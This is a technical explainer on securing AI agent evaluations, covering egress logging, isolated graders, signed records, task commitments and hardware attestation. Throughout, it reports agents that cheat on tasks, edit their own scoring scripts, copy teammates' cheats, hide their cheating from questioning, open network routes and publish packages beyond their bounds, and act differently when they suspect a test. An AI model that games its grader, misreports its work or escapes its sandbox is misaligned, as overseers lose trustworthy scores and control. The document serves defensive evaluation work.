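**Traffic should be logged on the host machine or the proxy, where the agent can't reach the log.** An agent with full control of a container can change any record kept inside it. The log should record the time, the run, the destination, the amount of data and whether the proxy allowed the request. Logging is necessary even after a clean test, because an agent may open a new route during the run, as OpenAI's models did. If the policy is "no network", any successful outside connection is a fault, so the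 log is quick to check.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a log of destinations doesn't show what the agent read. A proxy can decrypt the traffic and save the pages, but it has to present its own security certificates, which the agent may notice. When Mythos 5 encountered genuine certificates that it didn't recognise, it took them as a sign that it was in a simulation. An evaluator who decrypts traffic should consider whether doing so could change the agent's behaviour.

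**Put the policy and the test result in the manifest.** A declared policy describes only what someone intended. For task 37 with a package mirror, the entry might be:

```
network:
  policy: package mirror only
  mirror: Debian and Python packages, 2023-09-04, downloads only
  model access: from the harness, not from the containers
  provider web search: off
  proxy image: sha256:<digest>
  egress test: 2026-11-30 08:12 UTC, all 14 routes closed
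  egress test output: sha256:<digest>
  traffic log: sha256:<digest>
  prompt: sha256:<digest>
```

The entry includes "downloads only" because a package registry also accepts uploads. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model published a package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python. For tests with search, the entry also needs the date of the stored pages and the version of the search program.

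Anthropic recommends that the prompt state which targets and actions are allowed, and that it phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the network is misconfigured, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Changing the wording may also change the score, so old and new results need a fresh comparison.

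Anthropic also wants a monitor to watch each run and stop it if the agent goes out of bounds. This protects outsiders, but it creates another kind of interrupted run. Counting stopped runs as failures would give a low score to an agent that was good at finding ways out, and excluding them would hide the behaviour. The evaluator should decide how to score stopped runs before the first run, and publish the number of them next to the score.

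## Protecting and signing the record of a run

The traffic log, the transcript, the grading code and the correct answers all have to sit outside the container because an agent can change anything inside it. If the agent can edit any of them, signing the finished record only preserves the agent's edits. An evaluator therefore has to prevent the agent from editing the record first, and then make any later changes detectable, including those by the evaluator's own staff.

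### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, lists the share of runs in which agents using each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, but also freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, so outsiders can't check how it decided what counted as cheating.

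A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hacking tasks, where much of the skill is getting around restrictions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cyber tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the success rate without cheating was 26.1%. Passes obtained by cheating made up about 15% of the baseline runs, compared with the 0.3% of logs that CAISI found on Cybench. Differences in models, tasks and definitions may explain part of that gap.

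The strictest prompt against cheating reduced Kouremetis' measure of it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a prompt against cheating increased it. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because UK AISI found that models didn't reliably report their cheating. It also found that their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

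### Separating the agent from the grader and the log

Four design rules limit what a cheating agent can do to the record:

- The harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.
- The grader runs in a fresh environment that the agent never touched.
- Answers and hidden tests arrive only at grading.
- Logs go to append-only storage, where the harness can add entries but can't change or delete them.

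Inspect follows the first rule. Its main process holds the connection to the model, the correct answers and the log. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that when the model issues a shell command, the tool's code runs in the main process and passes the command into the sandbox. Only the output comes back. A Docker Compose sandbox plugin is enough for the two containers in task 37, a Kubernetes plugin runs larger collections of containers, and a Proxmox plugin provides full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

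The boundary is weak where the harness processes the agent's output, because the agent controls that text. UK AISI has warned that agents may one day use injection attacks to reach Inspect's Python code. Custom tools need particular care, because a tool that runs the agent's output as Python in the main process gives the agent control of the harness, including the answers and the log.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested agents that could edit their own grader. The agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and the script that computed the score was in their workspace. They edited the script in about half of the runs, although the prompt only asked for a better score. When the harness computed the score with an untouched copy kept outside the workspace, the edits had no effect, but the median run took 25% to 31% longer. The rate of one half may not generalise. It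 counts any edit to the script, the two language models were small, and two agent designs contributed equal numbers of runs, so one design could account for most of the edits.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that both changed the scoring script and read the held-out test data, with 120 runs per model for each defence. The attack on the test data succeeded every time when the harness only used the outside scorer, as did the attack on the scorer when the harness only blocked access to the data. With both defences, neither attack worked in any run. An evaluator therefore has to both protect the grader and hide the answers.

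For a task that ends in a file, such as a working exploit, the harness can start a new container from the original image, copy in only that file, add the hidden tests and run them. The agent produced the file, so this container needs the same isolation as the first. In Task 37, the flag has to be in the database from the start for the agent to steal, so the harness can instead generate a new flag for every run and write it into the database when the container starts. This doesn't change the image's digest, and a flag from an online write-up or an earlier run no longer passes.

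Runs also need protection from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents who had seen no one else's work cheated, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't help much, since most agents still copied it. An agent that finds the remains of an earlier attempt may therefore learn to cheat from it, even if the evaluator caught the earlier agent.

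To protect the log, the harness sends each event to a separate machine as it happens. A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry r_i gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If someone edits entry 12, its hash changes and so do all the later ones. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling the actions of AI agents, uses such a chain. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain after an edit, so the harness should regularly send the latest hash to another organisation.

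Neither append-only storage nor a hash chain can reveal an event that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that recorded every expected model call and tool call in ten test scenarios, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for. An evaluator can catch some omissions by comparing the number of model calls in the log with the provider's bill.

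### From a log to a signed statement

After a run, the evaluator has a folder of results and transcripts. The software industry already has a format for signed claims about files, from the open-source project in-toto. Version 1.1 of its framework has four layers: a predicate that contains the claim, a statement that ties the claim to a file, an envelope that holds the signature, and a bundle that groups several envelopes.

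in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the statement four fields:

- "_type" identifies the version of the format.
- "subject" lists one or more files, each with a digest and an optional name.
- "predicateType" identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a test result.
- "predicate" contains the details.

A verifier matches the subject by digest alone, so renaming a file does not affect the claim. The signer puts the statement in an envelope, commonly in the DSSE format. The envelope contains the exact bytes of the statement, a label for their type and one or more signatures. Each signature covers both the label and the bytes, which prevents anyone from presenting the signed bytes as a different kind of message.

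A recipient first checks the signature with the signer's public key. They then compute the digest of the file they have and compare it with the digest listed in the subject. If both checks pass, they confirm that the predicate type is one they know how to interpret, and only then read the claim.

in-toto already has a predicate for test results. It has fields for an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. autogov, a tool that uses it, allows the overall result to be PASSED, WARNED or FAILED. This works for ordinary software tests but not for a score that varies between runs. An evaluator could list the 41 tasks that the model solved, but there is no field for a success rate over several attempts or for the temperature.

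in-toto's maintainers accept proposals for new predicate types, but they don't appear to have approved one for AI evaluations so far. Individual tools fill the gap in their own ways. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation*, for example, documents an open-source program that creates DSSE attestations for evaluation runs. Records of what a program did while running are no more settled. cicd-sensor's *Attestation predicate* warns that no industry standard exists for them and that its own format will change.

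### A signed record for the 100-task suite

Until a standard predicate exists, the evaluator can define one. For the 100-task suite, the statement might look like this, in a layout that is easier to read than the actual JSON:

```
_type: in-toto statement, version 1
subject:
  name: results.json
  digest: sha256:<digest>
predicateType: agent evaluation record, version 1
predicate:
  images: sha256:<digest of the list of 100 image digests>
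  harness: sha256:<digest>
  scaffold: sha256:<digest>
  tasks: sha256:<digest of the list of 100 commitments>
  grader: sha256:<digest>
  model:
    name: example-model-2026-11-01
    access: provider's hosted interface
    weights digest: unavailable
  sampling: temperature 1.0, reasoning effort high, no fixed seed
  limits: 2.5 million tokens, 2 hours, 4 processors, 8 GB memory
  host: kernel 6.12, Intel-compatible
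  network: sha256:<digest of policy, egress test and traffic log>
  plan: sha256:<digest>, logged 2026-11-28
  runs: 1 planned, 1 started, 1 finished
  attempts: 100 started, 0 interrupted
  transcripts: 100, Merkle root <hash>
  score: 41 of 100
  run time: 2026-11-30 09:00 to 17:20 UTC
```

The subject of the signed statement is the results file, which lists a pass or fail for every task. A hosted model can't be the subject because the evaluator has no model file from which to compute a digest. For an open model, the weights could be a second subject. Anyone with the results file can recount the 41 passes, and they can check the image digests by rebuilding the images if the builds are reproducible. The model's name is much weaker evidence, since the provider can change what it serves under that name.

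The record should take sampling settings and limits from the harness as it ran, not from a configuration file written beforehand. A provider's interface may ignore a setting, as happened with the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch AI tested, so the transcripts should include the raw requests and responses.

### Who holds the key

The agent must not be able to reach the signing key, or it could sign a record of its own. SLSA, a set of security levels for software builds, has a similar requirement. The levels in version 1.2, as SLSA's *Build* sets them out, are:

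| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how someone built the software | Catches mistakes but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps the key away from the build steps and stops builds from influencing one another | Makes changes during the build very hard |

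An evaluator can use these levels for the 100 images. A Level 3 record is especially useful for an image that nobody can rebuild exactly. The levels don't cover test runs, so an evaluator can't claim Level 3 for an evaluation, but its two extra controls are still useful there: a separate service signs the record, and no run can affect another. SLSA describes defeating Level 3 as beyond the capabilities of most adversaries. A model being tested for hacking ability may be more capable than most, so the signing service should run on a machine that the sandbox can't reach.

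A recipient also needs to know who holds the signing key and whether the signer has made conflicting statements. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) draws on Sigstore, a public signing service, to argue that signatures are useful in practice only with established identities, agreed sources of trust and a public record that others can monitor. Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an existing account, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signature in a public log called Rekor.

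A transparency log is append-only. Without sending the whole log, its operator can provide an inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof, which shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing any old entries. The proofs stay small as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. The same method has protected website certificates for years.

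If the evaluator signs a score of 41 in November and a score of 33 for the same run in December, both entries stay in the log, but someone still has to look for the earlier one. The log's operator could also show different versions to different people, so some logs have independent witnesses sign their current state. Even if a published entry contains only a digest, the signer's identity and the date reveal who is testing and when, which may be a problem for a government's classified evaluations. In that case, the evaluator can keep a private log and have an outside body witness its state.

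### Disclosing one transcript out of 100

Transcripts of cyber tasks can contain working exploits and secret tasks, so an evaluator may not want to publish all of them. With a Merkle tree, the evaluator can commit to 100 transcripts with one hash and later disclose any one of them.

The evaluator hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With a random string called a salt for each transcript, the rules are:

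leaf_i = H(0 ‖ salt_i ‖ transcript_i)

parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as a transcript. Since 100 is not a power of two, the usual method splits the tree into transcripts 1 to 64 and 65 to 100, then splits each part the same way.

Suppose an auditor asks for transcript 37. The evaluator hands over the transcript, its salt and seven hashes, which cover:

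1. transcript 38
2. transcripts 39 and 40
3. transcripts 33 to 36
4. transcripts 41 to 48
5. transcripts 49 to 64
6. transcripts 1 to 32
7. transcripts 65 to 100

The auditor hashes transcript 37 with its salt, then combines the result with each of the seven hashes in turn. If the final result equals the root in the signed record, the transcript is the one the evaluator committed to. The seven hashes take up 224 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other 99 transcripts. If the auditor chooses which transcript to check after the evaluator has published the root, the evaluator can't prepare a clean transcript specially for the check.

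For 100 transcripts, a plain list of hashes would also work and would take up only 3.2 KB. The hash tree matters more for large collections. In a set the size of Anthropic's 141,006 cyber runs, checking one transcript would require 18 hashes with the tree, instead of a 4.5 MB list.

Evaluators can apply the same method within a transcript by making each message a leaf. They could then withhold, for example, three messages that contain an exploit and still prove that the others are unchanged. The auditor can see that messages are missing but has to trust the evaluator's reason for removing them. NovaFabric handles this with a signed statement about what was removed. In testing, its filter found all 14 types of planted password and key and flagged none of the nine harmless decoys. Working exploits are much harder to recognise than passwords, so a person would have to check for them.

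### Committing to secret tasks

An evaluator who publishes the tasks before the run gives developers a chance to train on them. Keeping them secret leaves readers unable to tell whether the evaluator replaced the difficult ones afterwards. A salted hash avoids both problems. For each task, the evaluator generates 256 random bits as the salt and publishes

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ task)

The salt prevents outsiders from finding a short flag by hashing every candidate, because they would also have to guess the salt's 256 bits. When the evaluator reveals the task and its salt, anyone can recompute the commitment. The evaluator can't produce a different task with the same commitment.

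All salts need the same fixed length, because otherwise the evaluator could move the boundary between salt and task and claim to have committed to a slightly different text. Each task needs its own salt, so that revealing one task doesn't expose the rest. The evaluator also has to commit to the total number of tasks. Without that, an evaluator could commit to 200 tasks and reveal only the 100 with the most convenient results, without breaking any commitment.

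A commitment shows that a task existed in exactly this form on a certain date, but not that the task was solvable or that the developer never saw it. An auditor can check solvability only after getting the task, which may require a confidentiality agreement.

### Committing to the number of runs

A score can be misleading even if the run's transcript, digests and signatures are all genuine, because the evaluator may have chosen which run to report. Suppose the model solves 40 of the 100 tasks on average, with the worst-case standard deviation of 4.9 tasks described earlier, and a developer wants a score below 35. A single run has about a 13% chance of giving that result, but the chance rises to 50% if the developer makes five runs and reports the lowest score.

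To rule this out, the evaluator writes a plan before the first run. It states the model, the suite, the number of runs, the number of attempts per task, the rule for interrupted runs, how to calculate the score, and the threshold that will count as dangerous. The evaluator hashes the plan and has an independent authority sign the hash and the time. The usual standard for such timestamps is RFC 3161. The harness then logs an entry when each run starts, before the first request to the model, and another when it ends. If the plan lists five runs and only four have a result, a reader can ask what happened to the fifth.

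Manifund's *PRML*, a funding application, describes an open-source tool for this. The tool puts nine fields into a standard file, hashes and timestamps the file, and can also enter the hash in Rekor. According to its developer, a valid receipt proves that the threshold came before the result, but not that the result is correct. The tool also can't yet link the plan to evidence from the run itself, which the developer calls its main technical gap.

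Few evaluators do anything like this. According to the same application, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that collects reports on AI evaluations, found its field for advance registration filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The developer also read 29 case studies from a Singaporean testing programme and could work out the decision rule in only three. These figures come from someone seeking money to fix the problem, and the application records an objection from an assurance firm, which said its assessment plans already set the criteria before testing. Such a plan can serve the same purpose if a client or regulator receives it before the run, but readers who don't receive it can't check its date.

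A logged plan can't prove that no other runs took place. An evaluator could rehearse under a different account, see which settings give the desired score, and then write the plan. A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time, so a run from last month could pass for a new one. To prevent this, the harness can derive the run's flags from a secret it committed to earlier and a random number that a public service issues after the plan is logged. Old transcripts will then contain the wrong flags. Evaluators could still rerun the evaluation after the number is issued, but a short period between the number's release and the signed result limits how many reruns are possible.

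### Whether the record is enough to reconstruct a decision

Even complete and unaltered transcripts may lack the information needed to support a particular claim. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a way to measure this. For any decision by the agent, an evaluator should be able to recover eight kinds of property:

- *Action recoverability*: which tools the agent called, with what arguments and results.
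- *Permission recoverability*: what the agent was allowed to do, and under which rule.
- *Monitor visibility*: what a monitor saw and how it scored the action.
- *Policy-state visibility*: which version of the rules applied at the time.
- *Responsibility attribution*: which agent, step or person the decision came from.
- *Counterfactual replayability*: whether someone could rerun the decision under changed conditions.
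- *Claim sufficiency*: whether the evidence as a whole is enough to settle the claim.
- *Evaluation-awareness confounding*: whether the record preserves signs that the agent knew it was in a test.

Each property has a list of required items, and its score is the fraction of those items that the record contains. Permission recoverability, for example, requires the requested action, the verdict, the rule and the authority behind it, so a log with three of these scores 0.75. Solozobov gives each claim the lowest score among the properties it depends on. Monitor visibility requires the type of material the monitor was given, the exact content and the monitor's verdict. If the log has only the verdict, a claim that the monitor found nothing suspicious scores at most one third, however detailed the rest of the log is.

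The software that Solozobov released is simpler. It checks twelve fields, such as the model version, the tools and the identity of the scorer, gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0, and takes the average. Solozobov applied it to four existing records:

| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| A public transcript of a coding agent | 0.458 |
| A public transcript of a web-research agent, with a judge's verdict | 0.458 |
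| An Inspect log of a run with a mock model | 0.667 |
| An artificial Inspect-style log made as a well-documented example | 0.833 |

Four records are too few to generalize about evaluations, and the artificial one scored highest. The real records range only from 0.458 to 0.667. These scores are somewhat generous, because two of the twelve fields come from the scorer or the score card itself. Without those two fields, both public transcripts would fall to 0.35. Their low scores are unsurprising, since nobody had prepared them as evidence for an evaluation. The lists of required items also reflect Solozobov's own judgement, and no one has yet tested them against what auditors need.

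None of the four records met the conditions for replaying a decision, partly because the tool never gives more than half marks for one of the fields that replay depends on. A more informative finding is that all three real records named a model but none identified the exact version. The signed record for the 100-task suite would have the same weakness, because the evaluator cannot compute a digest of a hosted model.

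Replay can also fail when tool responses are missing. In NovaFabric's tests, the system supplied every model response from storage in all ten scenarios, but eight of the ten workloads that used tools did not finish because it had no stored replies for the tools. An evaluator who wants others to replay a run therefore needs to save the tools' output as well as the model's.

### When the signer is wrong or lying

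The signature on the 100-task record shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but the score can still be wrong. If the grader rejects correct answers because of a rounding rule, as the one for CORE-Bench did, the evaluator will sign the wrong score without knowing it. Keeping the transcripts makes it possible to regrade the run later and publish a corrected record next to the original.

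Dishonest evaluators are harder to guard against. An evaluator could test a weak model and enter the name of a strong one, or write 100 transcripts without running anything. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever controls NovaFabric's key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. The timestamp and the public log don't help, because a false record can be timestamped and logged just like a true one.

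Lying about a run is harder when other parties sign parts of the record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that an agent's log is usually produced by the party whose activity it records. In Figuera's draft protocol, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that independent witnesses countersign. In an evaluation, the model's provider could issue these receipts and include the exact model version in each. An outside evaluator would then need the provider's help to name the wrong model or to hide extra runs made through the same account.

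Receipts signed by the provider work less well when the provider is also the developer that wants a low score, because it could sign false ones. Receipts also don't cover the containers, the harness or the grader, which usually run on the evaluator's own machines. No outside party sees what happens there, so any independent evidence has to come from the hardware.

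## Proving with hardware which code ran

In hardware attestation, a key inside the chip signs a list of the software that the machine has loaded. This usually happens in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the processor encrypts so that neither the machine's owner nor a cloud company can read it. The first TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected only a single program and a small amount of memory. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, have been able to join a TEE since the H100.

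### How attestation works

The chip maker burns a secret into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private key from this secret, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware hashes the kernel, for example, and the kernel's start-up code hashes the application. This is measured boot. The hashes go into measurement registers, which software can extend but not overwrite. Adding a component to a register R works like adding an entry to a hash chain:

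R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. Someone who swaps the kernel has no practical way to restore the expected value. According to AWS, Nitro Enclaves use one register for the whole image file, another for the kernel and a third for the application.

The signed list of register values is a quote, or attestation report. To get one from a machine that will run secret tasks, an auditor goes through these steps:

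1. The auditor sends the machine a fresh random number, the nonce.
2. Software in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and passes the nonce and the new public key to the chip.
3. The chip signs the register values, its firmware version, the nonce and the public key.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate, checks the nonce, rejects outdated firmware and compares the register values with the expected ones.
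5. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the tasks with the public key and sends them.

Without the nonce, the operator could start altered software and send a quote saved before the change. If the quote didn't include the public key, the operator could also get a genuine quote from a machine running the expected software and receive the tasks on a different one.

When a model runs on a GPU, the GPU needs to be checked too. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about generative models, requires the protected virtual machine to obtain a signed report from the GPU. Attestation can fail without an attack. NVIDIA warns that some of its GPUs can fail after an automatic repair switches off a faulty memory channel, because older drivers don't recognise the changed hardware.

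### Where the expected value comes from

If a developer supplies both the machine and the expected register values, a match shows only that the machine loaded the developer's image. The grader in that image might still reject half of the correct flags. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note that without reproducible builds, a user can tell that an enclave (another word for a TEE) runs some fixed software but not which software. The auditor has to rebuild the image from source that somebody has read and calculate the expected register values from the rebuilt image. Solarin's test of Dockerfiles showed that most images aren't ready for this.

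Not every reader has to rebuild the image, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. But only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, because the processor's firmware is closed. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable, because the maker's key signs the quote anyway and an operator can't vary this firmware to target a particular user.

Digital signatures can also prevent outsiders from reproducing a build. The operating system for Google's Confidential Space, which Trask and colleagues used, has open source code and published reference values, but each build takes a private signing key as an input. Nitro Enclaves avoid this problem by recording the signing certificate in a separate register, so anyone with the source can still recompute the registers for the image, kernel and application.

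### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a complete audit protocol from these parts in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They assume that the developer won't hand over its weights, the auditor won't show the developer the test, and a third party owns the machines.

The protocol's optional first step prepares the model. A TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes a quote containing the public key. The developer checks the quote and sends the encrypted model. Code in the TEE compresses the model to lower numerical precision, hashes the original and compressed versions, and returns the compressed one to the developer. It also publishes a signed statement that the model with the second hash is a compressed version of the model with the first.

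For the audit, a fresh TEE publishes a new quote. The developer and the auditor each check it, then the developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted audit code and data. The TEE runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the TEE. It outputs a single aggregate result, which it publishes in a transparency log with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, audit code and data. The TEE then shuts down.

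The last step links later answers to the audited model. The TEE that serves users downloads the audit's signed statements from the log and includes them in its own quote. It loads the developer's weights only if their hash matches the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This would fill the gap in the signed record for the 100-task suite, where the hosted model's weights had to be marked "unavailable".

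In the protocol's explanation, the final audit statement covers the result, but the published pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the audit to the signing function. If an implementation followed it literally, someone could attach a different score to a valid signature, so implementers should include the result in the signed data. The pseudocode also omits protection against replay, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

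Compression is a larger concern for dangerous capabilities. The protocol lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. If compression weakens the model, the audit will understate the danger. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

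### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at 4-bit precision in a Nitro Enclave. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. They repeated the test on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a GPU with the model at 16 bits.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
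|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure compares a CPU without an enclave ($2.61) to the GPU ($0.12). With the enclave, the cost is $5.80, or about 48 times that of the GPU. Very little of this gap comes from encryption, since the enclave slowed the same four cores by only 10%. The enclave doubled the price because it needed a larger machine, and the rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

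At these speeds, an agent run of one million tokens would take 1,000,000/1.84 ≈ 543,000 seconds in the enclave, or about six days, and cost $58. On the GPU, it would take 83 minutes and cost $1.20. If all 100 tasks were that long and ran one after another, the suite would take almost 21 months in the enclave and less than six days on the GPU. These estimates are rough because models read text faster than they write it and the GPU may have reached its speed by handling several requests at once.

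### The overhead on GPUs by late 2026

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Measured overheads on GPUs are much lower. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that protection reduced the H100's throughput by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 when it was well configured. A 3% loss would add less than three minutes to the 83-minute run. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low figure, but they compared the same machine with protection on and off and also published the unfavorable results.

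With standard software settings, the loss was 30–40%. The CPU normally sends the GPU many small commands for each token, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software combined the commands into one recorded sequence, that factor fell to 1.04.

The overhead is relatively high for agents. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's H200 it is high when the server handles few requests with short inputs, and falls as the number of requests or the length of the inputs grows. An evaluator can reduce the overhead by running many of the 100 tasks in parallel.

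Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs couldn't work together. A year later, Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on four protected GPUs with about 1.5% overhead. They didn't measure models spread over several machines. They also didn't measure how long start-up and attestation take, which would matter for a suite that starts new machines for every task.

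A TEE can also change the test. Nvidia disables detailed profiling and restricts the usual timers on protected GPUs because they could leak secrets. An agent asked to make GPU code faster would lack some of its normal tools, so its score might fall. Asad and Grunseid also found that earlier jobs could leave a protected GPU in a bad state. One early run showed a 16% loss on a workload when the true loss was 2%, so they rebooted between runs from then on.

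### What an agent evaluation adds

The prototype's benchmarks were fixed lists of questions, so one TEE could hold everything that affected the score. In the 100-task suite, the agent works on other machines, changes them and reads what they return. At least five parts need their own quotes:

| Part | What its quote has to cover | What could go unnoticed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Its code, the scaffold, prompts, sampling settings and limits | A clumsier prompt or a shorter time limit |
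| Task machines | Kernel, container images and starting data | A web shop that is harder to break into than its source code |
| Grader | Grading code and correct answers | A rule that rejects correct flags |
| Model server | GPU report, serving software and hash of the weights | A weaker model under the same name |
| Egress gateway | Proxy software and permitted destinations | An open route to the internet |

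Five valid quotes could still come from five different runs. To bind them together, the auditor's nonce can go into a run identifier:

run ID = H(nonce ‖ digest of the plan ‖ digest of the manifest)

Each part includes this identifier, its role and its temporary public key in its quote. The harness checks the other parts' quotes and then communicates only with the holders of those keys. When the suite finishes, the harness requests a final quote that covers the run ID, the digests of all the earlier quotes, the Merkle root of the transcripts and the score. An auditor who has rebuilt the harness knows that it performs these checks, but should still receive every quote.

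The closest published design is Omega, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025). Its report to the user covers the GPU, the software that coordinates the agents, the agent's code, the models, the user's input, the result and a nonce. Omega reuses the measurements of unchanged parts and measures only new ones, which would save time over 100 tasks. The parts don't all need the same brand of chip, since Intel and AMD enclaves can verify each other using a protocol described in *AI Identity* (2026).

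Task machines need special treatment because the agent is supposed to attack them. Their measurements record their state at startup and don't reflect later changes. An agent that takes full control of one may even be able to request a genuine quote containing data it chose. The harness should therefore never accept a result just because it comes with a valid quote from a task machine.

### Would it have caught the open network?

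Attesting only the task images would not have revealed the open network in Anthropic's tests, because an image's digest doesn't cover the machine's network connections. Trask and colleagues describe a similar weakness. If an enclave runs a remote-login server with its firewall disabled, an administrator can log in and change the code after the quote is sent.

A measured network policy could have revealed the fault, but only if the agent couldn't switch the policy off. In task 37 the agent works in a container, so the virtual machine outside the container can enforce the rules. They would drop all traffic except an encrypted tunnel to the gateway, which the virtual machine recognises by its attested key. The host could still connect the virtual machine to the internet, but the agent's traffic wouldn't get out. This fails if a task gives the agent control of the whole virtual machine, because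 the agent can delete the rules and the untrusted host controls which network the virtual machine is connected to.

Nitro Enclaves have no outside network connection, but an enclave can still exchange data with the machine that hosts it. A relay program on that machine could pass the data on to the internet without changing the enclave's measurements.

Somebody also has to read the policy. If Irregular, Anthropic's partner in those tests, had supplied a policy that allowed everything and given its digest as the expected value, the comparison would have succeeded. The auditor should build the gateway from the rule they want and calculate the expected value themselves. It is safer still for the measured harness to run the egress test, refuse to start if any connection succeeds, and include the test output in the final quote.

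### Attacks on the hardware

Everything so far assumes that only a genuine chip in a genuine TEE can produce a valid quote. Researchers disproved that assumption several times in 2025 and 2026.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign any attestation quote. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, which let them run unprotected GPU jobs that still passed the check. The Hacker News (2025) describes Battering RAM, a $50 device that works on Intel and AMD servers with older memory and passes start-up checks before it begins its attack. A third attack, DDRop, needs brief access to the machine and a part that costs under $200.

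The chip makers reply that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD announces in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. They suggest accepting quotes only from specific processors in places known to be secure. For an evaluation, this mostly rules out the developer's own data centre, since a developer that wants a low score would have both a motive for the attack and access to the hardware. At an independent cloud company, the attack would need an insider.

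Other attacks need only software, so a dishonest cloud operator could run them without touching the machine:

- *Fabricked*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, gave a malicious host access to protected memory on AMD servers and let it forge quotes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has released fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the version numbers that a verifier should look for in a quote, so a verifier who skips that check may accept a vulnerable machine.
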